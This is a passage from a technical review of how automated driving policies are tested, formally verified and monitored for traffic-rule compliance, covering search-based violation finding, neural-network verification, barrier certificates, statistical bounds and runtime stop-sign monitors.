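The exact ranking is uncertain because developers who compare their own tool with older ones may not get the best performance from the older ones. But every tool tested the same driving system, which could break all ten rules. A team that relied on LawBreaker would have seen no violations of eight of them. VioHawk missed a violation that ABLE found, of the rule against driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind it.

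### Learned drivers

Apollo is modular, so these results don't show how often an end-to-end policy breaks the law or how easily a search would find its violations. There is much less research on searching for violations by end-to-end drivers.

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. They tested two learned drivers, InterFuser and TransFuser++, in the CARLA simulator, using rules based on Virginia's driving laws. Each rule has a precondition, such as "another car is already at the intersection when the ego vehicle arrives", and a requirement that applies once the precondition holds. STADA works out the different ways the precondition can come true, then sets up starting positions and routes to match. It also speeds up other vehicles that fall behind the ego vehicle and slows down those ahead, so they stay close enough to interact.

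The preconditions allowed 15 physically possible variants. With 80 simulations per driver, STADA produced 12 of them. Random traffic produced 2 or 3, and ten times as much random traffic produced 5. So the rule never applied in most of the random simulations, and a policy that would always break it could have passed. Saha and colleagues measure only whether the situation arose and don't report how often the two drivers then broke the rule.

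No method could test the rule about overtaking through the opposite lane, because both drivers had learned to follow the vehicle in front and would not overtake that way. They comply with the rule as long as they keep following, but a later version trained to overtake would need a new test.

One rule failed for a different reason. Its precondition was so narrow that the tests could never have triggered it, because two cars had to reach an intersection within the same 0.05-second simulation step. When Saha and colleagues replaced "in the next step" with "eventually", STADA produced the situation with both drivers, the fastest cases taking 0.15 and 0.40 seconds.

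### Language models as search programs

An ordinary search program doesn't use the meaning of its inputs, such as the fact that one is a throttle setting. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced it with a language model. Their prompt contains the names and ranges of the inputs, the STL formula and the last ten attempts. For each attempt, it gives the robustness, the moment that determined it and the speed at several times. The model replies with one new set of input values, which the simulator runs.

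In the transmission example, GPT-5 mini found a violation of the speed rule on the first simulation in all ten runs. The best earlier tool, FReaK, needed 4.8 simulations on average. FReaK learns a simplified model of the system and calculates where that model would break the rule, so it needs at least one simulation before it can start. A smaller language model, GPT-5 nano, needed 25.2 simulations when the prompt contained only unnamed numbers, and failed in one of ten runs. When the prompt included the names and the formula, it needed 1.4. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues could read the reasoning of a third model, which had concluded that high throttle and low braking would exceed the limit.

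Across 21 specifications, the method with GPT-5 mini matched or beat every earlier tool on 14. It was weaker on systems whose inputs have no such obvious effect. On one rule for a neural-network controller, it succeeded in one run out of ten, while random search succeeded in all ten, taking 38.6 simulations on average.

None of the 21 specifications concerns a camera-based driver. The inputs of a traffic scenario have meaningful names, such as "pedestrian's walking speed", so a language model could probably predict which situations are difficult. It may be worse at predicting which harmless-looking image a particular network will misread, because that doesn't follow from general knowledge about driving. The method is also slow, with GPT-5 mini taking about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission problems. It is therefore useful mainly where simulations also take a long time.

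### Scenarios written as formulas

A search that only tries to make a car fail can produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) uses STL to describe the dangerous situation, including the condition that the ego vehicle can still escape.

In one example, a formula requires the car ahead to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, so that the ego vehicle would hit it if it carried on as before. The formula also defines when the braking becomes visible, and the ego vehicle may not respond until 0.6 seconds later. Each clause specifies the one vehicle whose motion may be changed to satisfy it. A solver starts from an existing traffic scene and changes the attacking car's path as little as possible to satisfy that car's clauses. It then keeps that path fixed and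 looks for a safe response by the ego vehicle.

Of 400 attempts with specifications written by the researchers, 71% produced a valid scenario, as checked by programs that shared no code with the specifications. The best alternative, a hand-tuned sum of objectives, reached 57%. When Zeng and colleagues let every clause move both vehicles, the success rate fell from 71% to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe was then to move the attacker out of the way.

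A language model can also draft the specification from a natural-language description. A program checks the draft for errors, such as a clause that lets the ego vehicle react before the danger is visible, and returns any errors to the model for up to three rounds of repair. Six language models made 698 attempts, 152 of which produced valid scenarios. In a separate test, drafted specifications produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 crash types, but four of those 11 had only one success.

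Zeng and colleagues then ran two learned planners on 100 valid scenarios from each of two collections of traffic scenes. They counted only departures from the road and collisions that were the planner's fault as failures, and traffic law covers much more than that.

| Planner and source of scenes | Failures in original scenes | Failures in generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner, nuScenes | 0% | 6% |
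| Flow Planner, nuScenes | 2% | 17% |
| Diffusion Planner, CommonRoad | 3% | 13% |
| Flow Planner, CommonRoad | 4% | 18% |

Further training on such scenarios reduced Diffusion Planner's failures in a set of critical tests from 36.8% to 34.0%. When the example responses also kept a 1.5-second gap to the attacker, failures fell to 26.7%, though the planner drove slightly less far in ordinary traffic. Both planners receive the positions of other vehicles directly, and Zeng and colleagues did not test end-to-end systems.

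### What an unsuccessful search shows

An unsuccessful search for violations is stronger evidence of compliance when the tool is better at finding violations that exist. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can break a certain rule. LawBreaker found violations for two of the ten rules in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. If it misses 80% of breakable rules, an unsuccessful search lowers the engineer's estimate only to 44%. With a tool that misses 10%, as VioHawk did, the estimate falls to 9%. These miss rates come from ten rules and one version of Apollo, and they could be quite different for a neural network. Engineers can measure them by testing the tool on a system with known faults, as in VioHawk's benchmark.

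Despite good results elsewhere, the search with GPT-5 mini found no violations on 4 of the 21 specifications in ten runs of up to 100 simulations. On those four, FReaK found a violation in every run, after fewer than 50 simulations on average.

Random testing supports a firmer conclusion if the scenarios are independent and representative of real driving. If each trip has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate, which is roughly 3/n. After 5,800 simulated trips without a violation, the rate could still be about 0.05%, and a fleet making 14 million trips could commit violations on about 7,200.

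The benchmark by Smirnova and colleagues has 5,800 test scenarios, made up of ten variants of each of 580 road layouts. If a policy tends to behave the same way in all ten variants, the effective number of trials is closer to 580, and a perfect score would be consistent with a violation rate as high as 0.5%, or about 72,000 trips.

An engineer would need about three million runs without a violation to show that violations occur on fewer than one trip in a million. SLaFE's simulations took roughly a minute each, so a thousand computers could finish in about two days. Choosing three million scenarios in the same proportions as they occur on real roads is the hard part.

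Search programs deliberately choose scenarios in different proportions from those in real driving. Suppose a certain kind of cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and a policy breaks a rule in half of these cases and never otherwise. Its true violation rate is one trip in 20,000, but a search that uses four-fifths of its runs on this cut-in will find violations in 40% of all its runs. Engineers could correct for this if they knew how often each scenario occurs, but nobody knows this for many of the scenarios a search can generate, such as the meteorite on a crosswalk that LawBreaker's scenario format permits.

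The failure rates Zeng and colleagues report also depend on how hard they required the attacking car to brake. When it had to brake hard enough to make the ego vehicle decelerate at more than 4 m/s², Flow Planner's failure rate in one group of braking scenarios rose from 14% to 57%. Such figures are useful for comparing two planners on the same scenarios, but not for estimating how often either would crash on the road.

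The 15,000 random attempts on the transmission problem show the opposite error. By the 3/n rule, they imply a violation rate of at most 0.02%, which is probably correct for randomly chosen pedal positions. But drivers don't choose pedal positions at random, and one who accelerates as hard as possible will cause a violation every time.

### What simulators leave out

Many laws go untested because the simulator can't represent them. Sun and colleagues could express 57 of the 60 Chinese rules they considered relevant, but could test only 24. Their simulator had no railway crossings and no traffic lights with arrows, and they couldn't test any of the 12 motorway rules.

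Their tests also bypassed perception. On the vendor's recommendation, they gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding obstacles, because its perception software was still under development. No violation could therefore start with an overlooked pedestrian. An end-to-end policy has no separate perception stage to bypass, so the simulator has to produce camera images. If these lack the glare and dirt of real ones, the search will miss some failures. A network may also react to something artificial in the images and break a rule it would follow on the road. Saha and colleagues ran all their simulations on one town map, in clear weather at noon.

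Simulated road users are another source of error. In STADA's tests, the other vehicles follow preset routes regardless of traffic law. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, all vehicles except the attacker and the ego vehicle keep their original paths, so one may rear-end an ego vehicle that has slowed down for good reason. The checking programs must not count such collisions against the ego vehicle. Delays between the simulator and the driving software can also cause violations that wouldn't happen in a real car. Sun and colleagues repeated each reported violation at least three times to rule out chance, but this wouldn't rule out violations caused by a delay that occurs every time.

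Companies have plenty of recordings from real cars, which would supply real images and traffic. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods carried out with practitioners, reports that the practitioners found AutoFuzz's approach promising. But many of their scenarios were recordings that they couldn't freely modify, so a search program couldn't move a pedestrian or delay a traffic light in them.

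## Proving properties of the neural network

A simulation covers one scenario at a time, but engineers can analyse the code of hand-written software to cover every combination of values at once. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules* with a tool called AVChecker. It extracts the code relevant to a driving rule, translates both the code and the rule into logic, and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions.

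Suppose the car's code lets it proceed when nobody is on the crosswalk, but the rule also requires it to wait for anyone about to step onto the crosswalk. The solver would search for a situation that meets the code's condition but breaks the rule, and return one with a pedestrian at the kerb. Zhang and colleagues checked Apollo and Autoware against 28 rules on crosswalks, traffic lights, stop signs and intersections, and found 19 true violations, seven of which could seriously endanger pedestrians or block traffic.

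A neural network is also a set of formulas, but its variables are pixel values and the outputs of individual neurons. None of these variables represents a pedestrian or a crosswalk, so AVChecker would have no code logic to extract. A program can instead prove a bound, which guarantees that the network's output stays within a given range for every input in a given set. If the network receives distances and speeds as numbers, a bound can express part of a driving rule, for example that the car always brakes when the gap is under 20 m and shrinking.

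### Bounding the output

A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a two-neuron network with output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 6 when x is between −5 and 2. It never does, because at most one of the neurons is active at a time, so the output is the absolute value of x, which is at most 5.

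With thousands of neurons, nobody can see the answer so easily. The simplest automatic method, interval arithmetic, works out a range for each neuron separately:

- x is between −5 and 2, so ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2;
- −x is between −2 and 5, so ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 5;
- the sum is therefore between 0 and 7.

The upper bound of 7 is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 6. It assumes that both neurons can reach their maximum together, which would require x to be 2 and −5 at once. The program can tighten the bound by splitting the problem on the sign of x. If x is between −5 and 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is at most 5. If x is between 0 and 2, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is at most 2. This proves that the output stays below 6 in both cases.

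Branch and bound computes a bound and, if it is too loose, splits the inputs or the possible signs at a neuron into cases and computes a bound for each. It stops when it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the limit. Each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce over a million.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Linear bound propagation replaces each neuron's fixed range with straight lines that depend on the input. Between −5 and 2, ReLU(x) never rises above the line 2(x + 5)/7, and ReLU(−x) never rises above 5(2 − x)/7. The two lines sum to (20 − 3x)/7, which reaches its maximum of 5 at x = −5. This proves the limit of 6 without any splitting, because both lines use the same x. In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, and the program still has to split. Choosing the right neuron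 to split also matters, and Davis (2026) found that evaluating possible splits in advance consistently sped up two leading verification tools.

### What current tools can prove

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools combine linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

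One group of problems concerns 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of the aircraft. When researchers first analysed these networks, checking some properties took days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

For images, the properties are much weaker. They usually require the network to keep its classification when the pixels change slightly. A benchmark built on German traffic signs uses three photographs for each network, so a proof covers only those photographs and near copies of them. It doesn't show that the network recognizes a faded stop sign, or the same sign from another angle. Another benchmark moves the camera, but by distances such as 10 micrometres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

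The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but in some of its problems only one pixel can vary. Transformers, the type of network used in language models and several of the driving systems that Guan and colleagues survey, are harder to verify than simpler designs, so the competition's pure transformer benchmark uses networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

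A proof also depends on the tool being correct. In the main track, the second-place tool gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. As a longer-term goal, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

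### From one output to a whole drive

To prove that a car keeps a safe distance over time, a program starts from a set of possible states, such as all gaps from 79 to 100 m, and bounds the network's outputs over that set. It then uses the equations of motion to bound the car's possible states one control step later, and repeats the process from there. Each computed set contains the true reachable set, meaning every state the system could be in at that step. If none of the computed sets overlaps the forbidden states, the rule holds for every starting state.

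*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The car is following another at about 30 m/s when the one in front begins to slow down at roughly 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s that is 52 m, close to the 54 m of the German rule of thumb. All four tools proved that the gap stays large enough, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds in the given ranges, but not harder braking, a vehicle that cuts in, or anything after the first five seconds.

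The equations also have to match the real system. Three of the tools assume that the network updates its command at fixed intervals, while the fourth, immrax, assumes that it reacts continuously. On a pendulum problem, the first three proved that the controller satisfies the rule, but immrax found that the controller violates it.

The main technical difficulty is that the computed sets grow faster than the true ones. Suppose a car is up to 1 m to either side of the centre of its lane, and the controller halves the offset at each step. After one step the car is at most 0.5 m off centre. A program that bounds the offset and the correction separately gets an offset of up to 1 m and a correction of up to 0.5 m, each in either direction. Because these bounds ignore how the correction depends on the offset, they include a car that is 1 m too far left and steers another 0.5 m to the left.

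| Step | True largest offset | Computed largest offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 7.6 m |

After five steps the car is almost exactly centred, but the program can't rule out that it has left the road.

Better tools preserve some of the link between each action and the state that caused it. Manganaris and colleagues describe several that do this by approximating the network with a polynomial in the state. Splitting the set of starting states also helps, but takes longer. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to prove a property of a simulated quadcopter by dividing the starting states into 1,024 parts. CORA, which represents sets differently, took 33 seconds.

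Some problems remain unsolved. In one, a spacecraft must keep to a speed limit that depends on its distance from another craft. Simulations suggest that the controller complies, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time", and no tool has solved the full problem. In another, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after the range of each of the four starting values was cut to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original combinations.

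Training can make a network easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. But all the controllers in the competition are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs. A network that takes even a low-resolution greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 inputs.

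Most of these proofs concern reaching one region or avoiding another, but traffic rules are often more complicated. Manganaris and colleagues describe a way to handle general STL formulas by building a second network that takes a starting state and returns the robustness of the resulting trace. An ordinary verification tool can then check whether any starting state gives negative robustness.

### Barrier certificates

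A reachable-set calculation covers a fixed period, and its errors accumulate. A barrier certificate avoids both problems. It is a function B of the state that is negative for all starting states and positive for all forbidden ones, and the system must never be able to move from a state where B is negative to one where B is positive.

Take a car approaching a red light at speed v, with a distance d to the stop line and brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable function is

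B = v² − 10d

At 13.9 m/s and 20 m from the line, B is −6.8 and the car can still stop in time. At 19 m, B is +3.2 and the car will cross the line. The boundary, where B is zero, is at about 19.3 m. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² from there, every metre it travels reduces both v² and 10d by 10, so B stays at zero until the car stops at the line.

To prove that a policy never runs the light, a program therefore only has to show that the policy brakes at 5 m/s² or more in every state on the boundary. This is a bound on the network's output over a set of inputs, so the program doesn't have to follow the car through time. A policy that acts only ten times a second would need a slightly larger margin, because the car could cross the boundary between two commands.

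For complicated systems, nobody can write down a suitable B, so researchers train a second network to serve as B. Training penalizes the network at sampled states that violate any of the conditions. As Manganaris and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold between the samples, so the learned certificate must itself be proved correct. Some methods use an SMT solver to find a state where it fails, add that state to the training data and train again. The 2025 competition included learned certificates for nine control tasks, with at most six state variables and about 4,000 parameters. Checking them required a model of the system's motion as well as the policy.

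Barrier certificates prove only that a system stays within a region. A related tool, the Lyapunov function, is a quantity that keeps shrinking as the system runs, which proves that the system eventually settles somewhere. Many traffic rules also depend on the past. To verify that a car stands still for three seconds at a stop sign, for example, engineers would have to add a timer to the state before looking for a certificate.

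### Proofs about cameras

To prove that the car brakes whenever the camera image shows a pedestrian on the crosswalk, an engineer would need a formula that defines the set of such images, and none exists. A second network could classify the images, but then the proof would depend on that network's accuracy. A proof about the closed loop also requires knowing which image the camera will record after each action. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, note that no interpretable equation connects the physical state with the pixels.

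Researchers therefore replace the camera with a generative network, which turns a state into an artificial image. This network and the driving policy together form one larger network, whose input might be the distance to an obstacle and whose output is the braking command. This also removes the need to define which images show an obstacle, because the specification can use the distance directly.

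The first such camera models were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which use random noise to vary the image. The noise has no physical meaning, so nobody knows which noise values correspond to realistic conditions. Geng and colleagues argue that engineers therefore have to set wide limits on the noise, and that the program then analyzes many images the real camera would never produce. Their own model uses no noise and generates exactly one image per state.

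They trained the image model to be most accurate at the pixels that affect the controller's action. To find these pixels, they covered one patch of the image at a time and measured how much the action changed. They also penalized the model when the controller reacted differently to the artificial image and the real one. On a braking task in the CARLA simulator and three simpler control tasks, the computed range of STL robustness was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Most of the remaining looseness came from the vision part.

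A model with one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) make this objection in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* and add inputs for physical conditions, such as lighting, each with its own range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges.

They tested their verification procedure on emergency braking. It first simulates many starting states to find failures with little computation, then applies increasingly compute-intensive proof methods to the rest. On a greyscale version with an existing GAN as the camera, the best earlier tool left 38% of the states undecided, while the new procedure decided every state. On a colour version with their own camera model, it decided over 80%. These figures include states for which the procedure found a failure, so they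 don't give the share of safe states. If one sampled start in a region fails, the procedure marks the whole region as unsafe.

Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the camera model is accurate. Both groups trained their models on simulated images. Geng and colleagues aim for a small *average* difference between the controller's actions on real and artificial images, but the average can be small even if there are rare large errors. If the real image led to an error of 5 m/s² in one state out of a thousand and no error in the others, the average error would be only 0.005 m/s². To transfer the proof to a real car, engineers would need a limit on the error in every state, which they can't calculate without a formula for the real camera.

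Busy streets are also a problem because describing them takes many variables. If the range of each variable is divided into ten parts, a scene described by a distance and a speed has 100 cells. Four pedestrians, each with a position and a velocity in two dimensions, add 16 variables, which multiplies the number of cells by 10¹⁶. Programs can split the ranges more selectively, but the published proofs concern scenes with only a few variables.

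### Statistical guarantees

When a proof is impossible, engineers can treat the whole system as a black box and draw conclusions from sample drives. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that comes close to a proof. It tests many starting states and estimates how quickly robustness, the margin by which a drive complies, can change between them. Suppose a drive keeps its distance with 0.4 m to spare, and moving the starting point by 1 m changes this margin by at most 2 m. Then every start within 0.2 m also complies. The conclusion fails if the estimate is too low, which could easily happen where a small change of position hides a pedestrian behind a van.

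Other methods provide no guarantees about untested states. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for regulators who can't inspect a robot's software. The regulator writes STL rules, scores recorded runs against them and reports the average and worst robustness and the average severity of violations. The developer then adjusts the training. The paper tests the procedure on a policy that plays the racing game *Mario Kart* and on a small wheeled robot in simulation.

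| Rule | Runs that complied before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Game: return to the track promptly | 8% | 99% |
| Game: don't accelerate in sharp turns | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: no long sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% |

The average improvement is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues give 43.8, apparently because one table's caption lists a gain of 53 points but the table shows 27.

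For the game, Sakano and colleagues recorded 100 runs of each policy on a single track, with the same goal and conditions, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the policy's choices. With one failure in 100 independent runs, the true rate of failing to stay on the track could still be as high as about 4.7%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to this track. The one remaining failure was also as severe as the worst one before retraining. They offer no statistical guarantee and leave rare events and the choice of test situations to other methods.

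Conformal prediction can turn a sample like this into a guarantee about the next run. If the new run comes from the same source as the 100 recorded runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the runs are ranked by robustness, so the chance that it scores below all the others is at most 1 in 101. More generally, the chance that a new run scores below the k-th lowest of n earlier runs is at most k/(n + 1). For example, if the tenth-smallest margin below the speed limit in 999 drives was 0.4 m/s, the next drive has at least a 99% chance of keeping at least that margin.

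This calculation needs no model of the car, the camera or the network, so it works for a policy of any size. NNV, one of the tools in the 2025 competition, includes a conformal mode for this reason. Kaulen and colleagues note that this mode can handle larger networks and input sets than NNV's other methods, but that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

The 99% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a worse result. It also applies to one new drive, and in a fleet that makes a million trips a day, 1% is 10,000 trips. To bring that 1% down to one in a million, the engineer would need at least 999,999 drives. The zero-failure bound requires about three million drives at 95% confidence.

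The method also assumes that the drives, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drives from a search for violations aren't exchangeable, because the search program chose each scenario in response to earlier results. Drives recorded in summer don't support a guarantee for winter.

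## Monitoring rule compliance during driving

A monitor can check a winter drive while it is happening, and it needs no model of the policy because it reads only the trace. Mehdipour and colleagues give two reasons for checking during the drive instead of afterwards: storing long recordings can be expensive, and a verdict after the drive comes too late for the car to recover.

### From formula to monitor

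Most monitors for LTL rules are automata. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses a type called a Moore machine. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for every state and input, and an output for each state. At each time step, the vehicle's software computes the rule's predicates, such as "the car is standing still", and passes them to the machine. The machine moves to its next state and outputs one of three verdicts:

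- "true" if every possible continuation of the drive satisfies the rule;
- "false" if every possible continuation violates it;
- "?" (undecided) otherwise.

The verdicts "true" and "false" are final. The machine doesn't need to store the recording, because its current state contains everything about the past that matters for the rule.

A monitor can never reach a final verdict on some rules, such as "whenever a pedestrian is waiting, the car eventually yields". Whatever the car has done so far, it could still satisfy or violate this rule later, so the monitor always outputs "?".

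Rules with time limits need timers or another method, such as the algorithm Mehdipour and colleagues describe, which simplifies the formula as the trace grows. For example, if a car has 60 seconds to leave an intersection, the formula that remains after one second requires it to leave within 59. For STL, a program can update robustness recursively. Under a speed limit, the new robustness is the smaller of the old robustness and the current margin below the limit.

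### A stop sign, step by step

The stop-sign rule by Maierhofer and colleagues, with shortened names, is:

G( passes_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light → O( G[0,3]( line_ahead ∧ standing ) ) )

In the test, "line_ahead" means the stop line is less than 1 m in front of the car, and "standing" means the car's speed is at most 0.1 m/s. A car passes the line when the line is ahead at one time step but not at the next.

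A monitor for this rule needs a timer and a note of whether the car has completed a stop. The timer runs while the car stands with the line ahead, and resets when the car moves. When it reaches three seconds, the monitor marks the stop as complete. If the car passes the line before that, at a stop sign with no working traffic light, it has broken the rule. Here is a driver who moves off too early, with one update per second:

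| Time | Distance to line | Speed | Timer | Verdict on this crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.5 m | 4.0 m/s | – | ? |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s | – | ? |
| 2 s | 0.5 m | 0 | 0 s | ? |
| 3 s | 0.5 m | 0 | 1 s | ? |
| 4 s | 0.5 m | 0 | 2 s | ? |
| 5 s | 0.1 m | 0.8 m/s | – | ? |
| 6 s | past the line | 2.0 m/s | – | false |

At 5 seconds the driver could still brake, stop just before the line and wait another three seconds, so the verdict becomes final only at 6 seconds. If the car had stood still until 5 seconds, the verdict on this crossing would have become "true" then, before the car crossed, because nothing it does later can undo a completed stop. The verdict on the whole rule would still be "?", since there may be more stop signs ahead.

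Running this formula on a moving car creates a problem that matters less for short recordings. The operator O ("once") has no time limit, so unless the monitor clears its memory after each intersection, a car that stops properly once will pass the check at every later intersection, even if it doesn't stop there. Maierhofer and colleagues assume one intersection per scenario and suggest updating the scenario frequently in a real vehicle.

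The other problem is that a car can cross the 1 m zone between updates. With ten updates per second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m from one update to the next. If no update falls inside the zone, "Line_ahead" is never true, so the car never "passes" the line, and the monitor doesn't detect a driver who didn't slow down at all. Faster updates would prevent this, as would checking whether the line lies between two successive positions.

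### Predicting violations

In the example, the monitor outputs "false" only after the car has crossed the line. The formula contains no physics, so the verdict is still "?" for a car travelling at 50 km/h one metre before the line. Bollig's definition also allows a monitor to use a model of the system and ignore continuations that the model cannot produce. With the 5 m/s² brakes from the red-light example, the verdict then becomes "false" 19.3 m before the line, about 1.4 seconds earlier, but by then the car can no longer stop in time. To leave half a second for a response, a warning would have to come about 26 m before the line. A careful driver might be about to brake at that point, so the warning can only be a prediction.

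In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict whether other vehicles will break a traffic rule, so that an automated car needn't wait to observe a violation. For each vehicle, they computed the robustness of a rule and its predicates over the past 1.6 seconds. From inputs like these, the network estimates whether the vehicle will be violating the rule at each of 20 moments in the next four seconds.

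The tests used recordings of German motorways. Speeding was easy to predict over the whole four seconds, because speeds on a motorway change little. Predictions about safe distance became less accurate further ahead, but were still better than those made by predicting the vehicle's path and then checking it against the rule. The networks couldn't predict unnecessary braking more than about two seconds ahead. Such braking by definition has no apparent reason, so there may be no pattern to learn.

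False alarms can also far outnumber correct ones when violations are rare. In these recordings, vehicles braked unnecessarily in 0.02% of time steps. Suppose a predictor catches 90% of these violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other time steps. In a million time steps, it would raise 180 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. With the same error rates, 92% of alarms about safe distance would be correct, because vehicles violated that rule in 11.5% of time steps. The networks' outputs also aren't the probabilities of a violation on the road, because Gressenbuch and Althoff raised the share of violations in the training data to 40%.

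*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) connects such predictions to a motion planner. A network estimates future violations of German motorway rules, and the planner penalizes them when it compares paths.

### When perception is wrong

A monitor doesn't observe the road directly. Software computes its predicates from camera images and other sensor data, and the effect of an error depends on where the predicate stands in the formula:

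| Error at a stop sign | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|
| Misses the stop sign | Rule doesn't apply, so violations go unreported |
| Sees a working traffic light that is actually switched off | Same |
| Sees a stop sign that isn't there | False alarm if the car drives on |
| Measures 0.2 m/s while the car stands still | False alarm |
| Places the stop line 0.5 m too far away | False alarm for a car that stopped 0.8 m before it |

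The first error, missing the stop sign, is the most dangerous. "Stop_sign" is part of the rule's premise, so if the detector misses the sign, the monitor's output is the same as on a road without one. The robustness value doesn't reveal the error either, because missing the sign can change it from negative, which indicates a violation, to plus infinity.

If the policy and the monitor use the same detections, a missed sign can cause a violation and also hide it from the monitor. Suppose the car misses one stop sign in 1,000 and drives through the ones it misses. A monitor that uses the same detections misses all of these violations. A monitor with its own detector, which misses one sign in 100 independently of the first, catches 99% of them, even though its detector misses signs ten times as often.

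An end-to-end policy may not output a list of detected signs, so engineers may have to build a separate detector for the monitor. This detector can still fail in the same situations as the policy. If they share a camera, both fail when the sun blinds it, and if they were trained on the same recordings, they may both miss a rare type of sign.

Errors can also arise between the sensors and the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for determining which rules a monitor can still check when observations are lost, corrupted, repeated or reordered. A speed limit is fairly resistant because repeating or reordering the readings doesn't change whether one of them is too high, and losing a reading can hide a violation but can't create one. The stop-sign rule is more sensitive. If the monitor counts readings instead of using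 their time stamps, one repeated reading can make a two-second stop count as three seconds.

### Other sources and uncertain verdicts

A map can include a stop sign that the camera misses. If the camera misses one sign in 100, the map lacks one in 50, and these errors are independent, both miss one sign in 5,000. But a monitor that accepts a sign from either source also has the false alarms of both, such as a mapped sign that the city removed last week. Maps are also least reliable where conditions change, for example at roadworks.

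Context can also help identify overlooked objects. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a method that infers them from the rest of the scene. Its first guess was right 87% of the time on two driving datasets.

When sources disagree about whether there is a stop sign, the monitor can treat the sign predicate as unknown. The verdict is then "true" if the car made a full stop, because it complied whether or not there was a sign, and "?" if it drove through, in which case somebody can review the recording. This is more informative than treating a missing sign as proof that no rule applied.

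Conformal prediction, the statistical method that can bound the robustness of the next drive, also works for individual detections. The detector returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If a car slowed down at a sign but didn't stop, the monitor reports a violation when the set is {stop}, but can't give a verdict when it is {stop, give way}. The method doesn't help if the detector misses an object, because then there is nothing to label.

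A monitor can also check whether the sensor data look unusual. *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* uses a separate program that scores how unexpected the driving system's inputs are, without access to the system's internal workings. A high score could be a reason to distrust a reading of "no stop sign". *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* addresses rules whose variables the sensors can't observe at all. It uses simulated data to learn short STL formulas that predict violations from what the sensors can observe.

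### A monitor for Chinese traffic law

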